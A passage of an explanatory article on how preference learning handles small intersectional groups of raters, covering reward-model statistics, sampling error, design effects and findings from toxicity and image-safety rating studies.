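# Small intersectional groups in preference learning: sampling error, pooled reward models and fair evaluation

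## How AI systems learn from raters, and what an intersectional group is

Preference learning is a family of methods for fitting an AI system to people's judgements of its output. In the simplest form, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. A developer gathers many thousands of these choices, fits a model that predicts them, and then trains the AI system to give answers that the model scores highly. Most widely used chatbots have gone through some version of this process. Any crowd of raters includes many people of some kinds and very few of others. A crowd of 250 may include more than a hundred women, ten Indigenous people and four or five Indigenous women. It is hard to establish what those four or five prefer, and even if a developer does so, their preferences may make no difference to the finished system.

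### What raters do

Some raters label single items, for instance by marking a conversation as safe or unsafe, while others compare answers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique a set of candidate answers. One instruction guide says that an excellent answer is accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Two careful raters can agree on every fact in an answer and still disagree about how much warmth is appropriate. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

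AI companies buy much of this work from specialist vendors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes deliveries in weekly batches and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. Its open questions include who the raters are, whether they form a diverse population, and how many people it takes to represent one.

Language models now judge many answers in place of human raters, and automatic checkers score answers in mathematics and programming by testing whether the result is right. No checker can settle whether a joke is offensive or a reply condescending, and Lambert notes that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. When a language model replaces human judges, it is also unclear whose judgement it approximates.

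Developers usually combine labels by majority vote, in which several raters judge the same item and the most common answer is kept. This treats the other answers as mistakes. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that researchers long regarded disagreement between raters as a defect in the data. In one short exchange from their data, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the chatbot's reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure, so a majority vote labels it "unsafe". But that label depended on who the raters were, because 70% of the 23 Black raters chose it, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, and a vote among the White raters alone would have found no majority for it.

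### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons are treated differently because a developer wants to predict how people would judge answers that no rater has seen. In the standard method, the developer first trains a language model to answer questions, then collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them, and finally tunes the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a single number that the reward model returns for a question and an answer.

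Raters often record their choice on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. To connect these wins with scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

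$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores.

To build the reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and attaches a small component that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns a high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. For example, the penalty is 0.22 if the model gave the answer the rater chose an 80% chance, and 1.61 if it gave that answer a 20% chance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning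 models, used this method with an open language model of 72 billion parameters. It made only one pass through its human comparisons because longer training gave worse results.

The formula includes the question and the two answers but not the rater. This assumes that all raters have the same underlying preferences and that differences between their choices are random, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. A pooled reward model is one that a developer fits to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them.

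Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39 in favour of A. If they split 50 to 50, the gap is zero. An even split can arise because all 100 people were indifferent and chose more or less at random, or because two camps of 50 held firm and opposite views. The pooled reward model assigns the same scores in both cases.

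### Tuning a model against the scores

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces text that exploits errors in the reward model, such as long-winded answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

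$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the model gives to questions $x$. The second measures how far the tuned model $\pi$ has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, which practical algorithms approximate:

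$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal tuned model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. If raters again split 80 to 20 in favor of answer A over answer B, and the starting model gives both equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model gives A four times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. A smaller $\beta$, meaning a lighter penalty, makes the model favor A more strongly than the raters do. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 16 to 1, so A appears 94% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about a million to one.

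Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Its derivation starts from the exact solution above and the Bradley–Terry formula, so, as Liu and colleagues note, the method still assumes one common scale of quality.

### Single-attribute groups and intersectional groups

A developer who wants to know whose preferences a dataset contains has to group the raters. The simplest way is to use one characteristic at a time. All women form a single-attribute group, and so do all South Asian raters. South Asian women, who share both characteristics, form an intersectional group.

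The idea comes from American employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) argued that courts examined race and sex separately and so overlooked Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and had later laid off every Black woman hired after 1970. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964. It advised the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim in another lawsuit and would not let them combine the two claims, for fear of creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, a different court considered Black women separately, which left the plaintiff with too few people for a statistical case, since two more promotions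 would have brought Black women up to their expected share of supervisors. Crenshaw compared Black women's position to standing at a crossroads, where a car may come from either road or from several directions at once. She argued that they sometimes suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, in a form that the sum of racism and sexism does not describe.

That last claim has a counterpart in statistics. In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of women and men from two ethnic groups, A and B, choose between answers X and Y. The cells show how often each group chooses X.

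| | Group A | Group B | Both ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Men** | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| **Women and men** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each of the four intersectional groups leans four to one toward either X or Y, but women, men, group A and group B each split evenly overall. Anyone who saw only these overall figures would reasonably conclude that neither gender nor ethnicity is related to the choice. A pooled reward model would give X and Y equal scores.

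An interaction effect is the part of an intersectional group's difference that the separate effects of its characteristics do not account for. In the table, neither being a woman nor belonging to group A shifts the average, so adding the two effects predicts 50% for women of group A. The true figure is 80%, so the interaction effect is 30 percentage points.

An intersectional group can stand out without any interaction. If the four cells were instead 80% for women of group A, 60% for women of group B, 60% for men of group A and 40% for men of group B, the overall average would be 60%, and women and group A would each be ten points above it. Adding both effects to the average gives exactly the 80% for women of group A, so someone with only the margins could work it out. Whether there is an interaction depends partly on the scale, though. Converted into Bradley–Terry score gaps, the same percentages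 become 1.39, 0.41, 0.41 and −0.41, which show a small interaction.

In real data, the margins rarely hide everything, as they do in the first table. But Homan and colleagues did find strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender in safety ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women.

### Being mismeasured and being outvoted

The obvious remedy is to report results for every combination of traits as well as for each trait separately, but the number of combinations gives the court's worry about permutations some force. Homan and colleagues recorded four categories of gender, eight of ethnicity, three of age and three of education. That makes 288 possible combinations, more than the study's 252 raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous. If five of those ten were women, one woman's change of mind would move the result for Indigenous women by 20 percentage points. The group may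 have a distinct preference, but there are too few data to distinguish it from chance. This is the problem of being mismeasured, and the plaintiff in *Moore* faced a version of it. Recruiting more raters from the group would help. Where that is not possible, partial pooling, which pulls a small group's estimate towards the overall mean, can also help.

A small group can also be outvoted, even when preferences are measured perfectly. Suppose a group makes up 5% of raters and prefers answer X to answer Y 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers X 20% of the time. Overall, X wins 23% of comparisons, so a majority vote selects Y. A pooled reward model scores Y 1.21 higher than X, only slightly less than the 1.39 gap it would give without the group. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, tuning it on these rewards with $\beta = 0.5$ makes it answer Y about 92% of the time.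 Ten million more comparisons from the same mix of people would make the 23% estimate more precise, but the group would still be outvoted.

Whether that outcome is wrong depends on what the raters were judging. If X is a false statement of fact, the outcome is right. If they were judging whether a remark about their own community is insulting, it is much less clear that the other 95% should decide. Liu and colleagues describe this as a choice among targets, which include the average preference, separate preferences by group, a personal model of each user, and a compromise that holds up across groups. Collecting more data does not settle that choice, but most of the alternatives to the average require an estimate of what each group wants. A developer who wants to protect a small group from being outvoted therefore has to measure that group's preferences first.

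## Why estimates for small groups are so uncertain

Each attribute that a developer records divides the existing groups further, while the number of raters stays the same. With $n$ yes/no attributes, there are $2^n$ groups. Ten such attributes make 1,024 groups, so with 1,000 raters, at least 24 groups must be empty.

Most attributes have more than two values, so the number of groups grows even faster. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) give a European example with six attributes. Three are yes/no: whether someone is non-white, is cisgender, and has a same-sex orientation. Gender has three values, and there are nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, and finding 20 raters for each would take 51,840 people. Adding three age bands would bring the number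 of groups to 7,776.

Real crowds are also unbalanced, and combining characteristics makes small groups even smaller. Among the 252 raters whom Homan and colleagues studied, 10 were Indigenous, 134 were women and 50 had no education beyond high school. If these characteristics were unrelated, we would expect the crowd to include about one Indigenous woman with no education beyond high school. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) cites small samples as a reason why many evaluations hardly consider intersectional groups.

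Planning for balanced groups helps, but it doesn't guarantee them. For the collection that includes the "lynching tree" conversation, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) aimed for 120 American raters, ten in each of 12 groups formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups. They recruited 123 and removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest band and only 27 in the oldest. Some had also described themselves as multiracial, which added a fifth ethnic category, so the oldest band averaged between five and six people per ethnic category.

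### What 48 raters can establish

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's percentage tends to fall from the percentage in the whole population. For a share $p$ among $n$ raters it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. For a share near 70%, the interval extends about 40 percentage points either way with five raters, 20 points with 20 raters, 9 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many raters. The formula assumes a random sample of the group, which paid raters are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

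In the "lynching tree" conversation, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters objected, a gap of 34 points. The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of both shares:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{25} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{23}} \approx 0.135$$

That gives a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 61 points. The interval excludes zero, so there is fair evidence that Black raters were more likely to object. But the true gap could be 10 points or 55, and a developer might reasonably respond differently to each.

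Splitting both groups by gender leaves about 12 people in each cell. If the gap among the women is again 34 points, its interval runs from about −4 to 72, so a difference that looked fairly solid among 48 people is now compatible with no difference. Overall, women and men differed by only 6 points on this conversation (61% against 55%), and even with 57 women and 47 men, the interval for that gap runs from about −13 to 25.

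The standard error formula is unreliable for very small groups. If all five members of a group call a reply unsafe, then $p = 1$ and the standard error is zero, which implies perfect certainty. Bootstrapping, a common alternative, repeatedly redraws raters from the sample and measures how much the result varies. It also shows no uncertainty here, because every redraw gives the same five answers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 57% to 100% for this group.

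Small samples also hide real differences. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduced a true gap of 15 points in one group and counted how often a test detected it. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with five people in the group, and in about 95% with 120 people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose half of all raters call a reply unsafe, and a developer tests whether a group of five differs from them. Even if it doesn't, all five people would give the same answer once in 16 times by chance. The conventional threshold for significance is once in 20, so even a unanimous answer would not meet it. A finding of "no significant difference" for such a small group is therefore almost no evidence that the group doesn't differ.

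### Why interactions need still more data

So far the comparisons have been between two groups. To find an interaction effect, a researcher has to test whether the gap between Black and White raters is wider among women than among men, which means subtracting one uncertain gap from another.

The statistician Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, put a number on the difficulty, and his follow-up of 2023, under the same title, sets out the reasoning in full. Suppose $N$ people divide evenly into two groups, and individual answers vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each group's average comes from $N/2$ people. Splitting both groups by gender leaves four cells of $N/4$ people, and all four contribute their error to the interaction:

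$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap, which statisticians call a main effect. Gelman then assumes that a typical interaction is half as large as the main effect. For example, if the gap is 25 points among women and 15 among men, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. With half the size and twice the standard error, the interaction is only a quarter as large relative to its error as the main effect is. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

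For the "lynching tree" conversation, with 12 raters in each of four cells, the interval for the interaction extends about 53 points either way. If the true interaction were 17 points, half the observed gap, it would take about 770 Black and White raters to measure it as precisely, relative to its size, as the 48 raters measured the gap.

Researchers often design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect. Gelman calculates that such a study has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When the true effect is that small compared with its standard error, an estimate reaches significance only if chance makes it much too large, and the significant estimates are on average more than three times too big. A researcher who tests many interactions in a modest dataset and reports only the significant ones will therefore tend to exaggerate them.

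The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, which several readers of Gelman's posts disputed. If the gap is 30 points in one group and 10 in the other, the interaction is as large as the main effect, and four times the sample is enough. If the gap is 40 points in one group and absent in the other, the interaction needs no larger a sample than the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, distinguishes 12 types of interaction by shape and size because the required sample differs so much between them. It also notes that interactions are often modest.

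In the hypothetical table of ethnic groups A and B, where women and men had opposite preferences, the main effects were zero and the interaction was so large that a few dozen raters would be enough to detect it. By Gelman's measure, the difference between two gaps, the interaction is 120 points, four times the 30 points by which each cell departed from the sum of the separate effects. The standard error is also four times as large, so the choice of measure does not affect how easy the interaction is to detect. Preferences that reverse completely are probably rare. When planning a study, it seems safer to assume a milder pattern, in which two groups lean the same way and one leans further, which would take many more raters to detect.

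### Why more ratings from the same people help little

A small group can produce a lot of data. In Aroyo and colleagues' dataset, each of the 104 raters judged all 350 conversations, so the 23 Black raters supplied 8,050 ratings. But someone who is strict about one conversation tends to be strict about the next, so the hundredth rating from the same person adds much less information about the group than the first rating from someone new.

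Medical and educational researchers face the same problem when they survey many patients from a few clinics, or many students from a few classes. They describe it with a number $\rho$ (rho), the intra-cluster correlation. Applied to raters, it is the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from stable differences between people. Suppose $k$ raters give $m$ ratings each. The variance of the group's average is then

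$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

On the left, more ratings from the same people shrink the second term in the bracket but leave $\rho$ unchanged, because more answers from a strict person do not make that person typical. On the right, $\sigma^2/km$ is the variance that $km$ independent ratings would have. The factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$ is the design effect, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the same formula for it. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

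If ten raters give 50 ratings each and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$, so the 500 ratings carry as much information as about 46 independent ones. The effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho = 10/0.2 = 50$, however many more items these ten people judge. The table shows what happens when a developer buys 500 ratings from more people, again with $\rho = 0.2$.

| Raters | Ratings each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
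|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10.8 | 46 |
| 25 | 20 | 4.8 | 104 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 | 179 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.8 | 278 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

If $\rho$ were 1, each person's answers would all be alike, and ten raters would provide only as much information as ten ratings. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about clinics, where measuring more than one patient per clinic would add nothing if all the patients in a clinic were identical. Even a small $\rho$ matters when each cluster is large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which $\rho$ is only 0.01 but each cluster has 1,000 observations, making the standard error 3.3 times the value calculated by ignoring the clustering.

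In educational studies most values of $\rho$ lie between 0 and 0.2, so the example's value of 0.2 is at the top of the usual range. It may still be too low for safety ratings, since the variances in the simplest model that Homan and colleagues fitted imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.28 on that model's underlying scale. The 8,050 ratings from Black raters are equivalent to about 114 independent ratings if $\rho$ is 0.2, and about 82 if it is 0.28. These figures apply to the group's average strictness across conversations. On any single conversation the group still has 23 opinions, regardless of how many other conversations its members rated.

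Homan and colleagues advise developers with limited budgets to put more raters on each item and have each rater judge fewer items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparisons between AI systems. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, but on the DICES data, with one measure of error, the best number rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items.

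Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, followed much of this advice. They had 637 people judge how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were, and recruited them evenly from 30 groups formed by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each group had about 20 raters, and each rater judged about 50 images. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a group's 1,000 or so ratings are worth about 93 independent ones, which is enough for a useful estimate of how strict the group is on average. For any one image, though, a group such as young Black women usually has only one rater.

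### The worst-looking of many groups

A developer who has estimates for 30 groups will naturally look for the lowest. Suppose each group has 20 raters, each rater says whether a model's answers are satisfactory, and the true satisfaction rate in every group is exactly 70%. The standard error for one group is about 10 points, so most estimates will fall between 60% and 80%, but some of the 30 will fall outside that range by chance. On average, the lowest group will appear to be between 48% and 49% satisfied and the highest about 89%, a gap of about 40 points due to chance alone.

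The 95% interval for the lowest-scoring group does little to prevent a false conclusion, because it is meant for a group chosen in advance. In about two studies out of five, at least one of the 30 groups will score 45% or lower, and the interval around such a score excludes the true figure of 70%. Larger samples reduce the error, and with 200 raters in each group the lowest score would be about 63%. The error grows when the same people are divided into smaller groups. With 600 raters, the lowest score would be about 64% for six groups of 100 and about 35% for 60 groups of ten.

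A badly served group can be hard to distinguish from groups that score low by chance. If one of the 30 groups had a true satisfaction rate of 40% and the other 29 stayed at 70%, the badly served group would have the single lowest score in only about 70% of studies. In the rest, at least one other group would score as low or lower by chance.

Most summary measures of unfairness inherit this problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group. In simulations with about 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true variation, and they did so even when every group had the same true performance. The overstatement grew with the number of groups. For the variance between groups they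 derived its size exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

In the example of 30 equally satisfied groups, the true variance is zero, but the observed satisfaction rates will typically have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes this bias. Lum and colleagues warn in particular about comparing one characteristic with another. A model may seem to treat people less equally by language than by age only because the data has 40 languages and 15 age bands.

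Significance tests also produce false findings when many groups are compared. Comparing 30 groups in pairs takes 435 tests, and about 22 of them would be significant at the usual 5% level even if all the groups were the same. Rastogi and colleagues ran fewer tests. They checked whether raters in each of 41 overlapping groups, such as women or Black women, agreed with one another more than with outsiders. Chance alone would produce about two positive results, and they found 12. After they corrected for the number of tests, using a method that limits the expected share of false findings, three remained: Black raters as a whole, Black Millennials and Black members of Generation Z. South Asian women were among the nine groups that dropped out. Some of the nine may well have real differences that a sample of 20 raters per cell was too small to confirm.

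Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. A developer testing a single group of 20 against a known benchmark of 70% would flag a score of about 50%. With the simplest correction for 30 tests, which divides the 5% threshold by 30, the score would have to fall to about 38%. To reduce the number of tests, Sutariya and Petersen's (2025) *meval*, a statistical toolbox for evaluating medical imaging models, compares each group with people who differ from it on every characteristic that defines it. This takes far fewer tests than comparing all pairs. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, since any correction that counts only the chosen groups will be too lenient.

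Some of the same caution applies to the "lynching tree" conversation. Homan and colleagues picked it as an illustration, and the same raters judged 349 others. If Black and White raters had agreed on all 350, about 17 conversations would still have shown, by chance, a gap whose interval excluded zero. The history of lynching is a good reason to expect a real difference here, but an example chosen for its clarity probably overstates the size of the gap.

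Any rule that acts on the lowest score is vulnerable to these errors. Suppose a developer sees one group at 48%, retrains the model to serve that group better and then surveys 20 new members. If the true rate was 70% all along and the retraining did nothing, the new figure will probably be close to 70%, and the developer will conclude that the retraining worked. A max-min objective, which trains a model to raise the score of the group it currently serves worst, can also favour the group with the unluckiest sample. The easiest safeguard is to calculate how low the lowest score would fall by chance, given the number and sizes of the groups, and publish that figure beside the observed minimum. For example, a report would show an observed minimum of 49% beside an expected minimum of 48% or 49%.

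Another option is to report only on groups above a minimum size, which Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox allows. Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. A minimum of 50 raters per group would exclude all 30 groups that Rastogi and colleagues made an effort to recruit.

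## What toxicity and safety studies find about rater identity

The number of raters a small group needs depends on how far its judgements differ from everyone else's. Much of the evidence comes from content moderation, where raters judge whether an image is harmful or a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Several studies report clear differences between groups of raters, while others find that age, gender and ethnicity are almost useless for predicting how a particular person will rate. Both sets of studies measured gaps of roughly the same size, although their findings look contradictory.

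### The first large studies

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and answered questions about their background and their experience of harassment. The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and each received five ratings. Kumar and colleagues chose five after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments, and 78% of the comments came within 10% of their ten-person average after five ratings. The pilot tested how many raters it takes to approximate the whole crowd's average. With five raters per comment, a group that makes up 5% of the crowd will have no rater on about three-quarters of the comments.

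Kumar and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. If other raters would call a comment toxic 40% of the time, LGBTQ+ raters would do so about 52% of the time. Young adults and people who had experienced harassment also flagged more comments. People who regularly saw others being harassed flagged fewer, with odds about 0.78 times as high, perhaps because they had grown used to it. The study concluded that no single characteristic or experience determined how people judged toxicity. Raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments, partly because the sample favoured the kinds of comment that had divided people in a pilot.

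In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined whether people's beliefs explain such differences better than their demographics do. In one study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing but no hostility. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post had two White conservative, two White liberal and two Black raters. Everyone also answered questions about attitudes such as empathy, traditionalism and support for unrestricted speech.

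In the study of 15 posts, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring racist beliefs, such as denying racial inequality or resenting minorities, rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance in offensiveness scores (the square of the correlation), while race accounts for about 1% in this sample, which was 85% White.

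The subject matter explains part of that difference. One post asked why there is no white history month, and someone who denies that racial inequality exists will naturally see less racism in it. The questionnaire and the rating task therefore measure closely related things. For other kinds of post, other characteristics mattered. Traditionalists found the swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Sap and colleagues had expected White raters to judge African American English more harshly, but found no significant difference between White and Black raters. In the larger set of posts, conservatives tended to rate posts in that dialect as more racist. A single figure for "the effect of race" would average over all these cases.

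Sap and colleagues also compared human ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more closely with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people low in such beliefs (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

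For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither. Both studies above recruited a mixed crowd and compared its members afterwards. All the raters in Goyal and colleagues' pools were aged 18 to 35 and lived in the United States. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments, many of which mentioned the two groups. The pools differed significantly on questions about identity, such as whether a comment attacked someone for belonging to a group. Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate toxicity model on each pool's labels and compared the models' scores.

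The selection process may have narrowed these differences. Raters had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and they saw an explanation for each one they got wrong. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the screening to avoid teaching raters a "correct" answer to the question under study. But everyone who passed had learned a common standard for toxicity in general.

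The pools also had to be separate, so a rater who was both African American and LGBTQ could join only one. Goyal and colleagues asked the recruiting company to limit such raters to about 20% of the LGBTQ pool and 7% of the African American pool, in each case one and a half times the share in the national population. This allows a clean comparison of two single-attribute groups, but it splits Black LGBTQ raters across two pools, so they can't be compared with either group.

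### Thirty groups judging images

Rastogi and colleagues used 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender to plan DIVE, their image-safety dataset. The images came from a public challenge in which people tried to get image generators to produce something harmful from an innocent-looking prompt. Of the 1,000 images, 450 raised concerns about bias, 300 about sexual content and 250 about violence. Raters saw each image with its prompt and scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

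The groups differed modestly in how strict they were. A randomly chosen woman's score is higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure is 0.57 for Black and White raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands. These comparisons adjust for the raters' other characteristics and for the topic of the image. Black raters gave an average score of 1.20 out of 4, and White raters gave 0.77. When raters estimated other people's reactions, the probability fell from 0.55 to 0.52 for women and men, and from 0.57 to 0.53 for Black and White raters. A developer who asks raters whether "people" would find an image harmful will therefore see smaller differences between groups than one who asks raters for their own reaction.

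Two groups can be equally strict on average and still object to different images. To capture this, Rastogi and colleagues used a group association index:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement among members of the group}}{\text{agreement between members and outsiders}}$$

Both kinds of agreement use a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An index above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The table shows the results for Black raters and some other high and low values. Generation Z here means ages 18 to 27, Millennials 28 to 43, and Generation X 44 and older.

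| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Black, Generation Z | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Black, Millennial | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 | Yes |
| Black, Generation X | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 | No |
| South Asian women | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.15 | No |
| Latinx, Generation X | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 | No |
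| East Asian, Generation X | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 | No |

Black raters as a whole stand out mainly because they agreed less with everyone else. Younger Black raters also agreed more with one another, a generational difference that is lost when Black raters of all ages are grouped together. Agreement was 0.24 across all raters and only 0.33 in the most cohesive group, which is still much closer to chance than to consensus.

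Some of the low values may come from how the study defined its groups. It counted people in the recruitment platform's "Middle Eastern" and "East Asian" categories as East Asian, and those in the "Southeast Asian" category as South Asian. Middle Eastern and East Asian people have no obvious reason to agree about which images are harmful. The study also required at least a technical or community college education, so its results don't cover raters who left education after high school.

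DIVE has only about one rating per image from each of its 30 groups, so it measures a group's general tendencies rather than its view of any one image. Measuring agreement within a group also requires at least two members to have rated the same image. That is probably why the published indices cover only groups defined by one or two characteristics, such as Black women or young Black raters, and not groups defined by three, such as young Black women.

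Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how much the choice of raters would affect ordinary safety testing, in which three to five people judge each item. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everybody else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, each of these groups had 24 to 28 such images, or about 6% of the bias images, so a different panel would leave most decisions unchanged. But if those images stereotype the group that flagged them, its members' opinions matter most there.

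Existing safety checks flagged bias far less often than sexual or violent content. Rastogi and colleagues compared the raters' most common score for each image with a majority vote of people trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three passed 68% of the bias images, compared with 38% of the sexual images and 35% of the violent ones. They unanimously flagged only 16 of the 450 bias images. Measured against the raters' scores, all three missed many cases of bias.

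The size of that failure is hard to generalise from. The selection favoured images that had divided the policy-trained raters. Images that all of these raters had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but under 6% of DIVE, so the unsafe images that policy raters recognised most easily were mostly missing. The comparison also used the higher of each rater's two harm scores, which makes the crowd stricter. And because nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, the study cannot separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds. The contrast between the three types of harm is stronger evidence, since the same selection rule applied to all of them.

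### Predicting one rater's answers

If identity were a good guide to viewpoint, a person's demographics would help to predict their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each person's rating. The study combined five datasets, including Aroyo and colleagues' safety ratings, in which 2,614 people had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of short texts. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number unique to the rater, or both.

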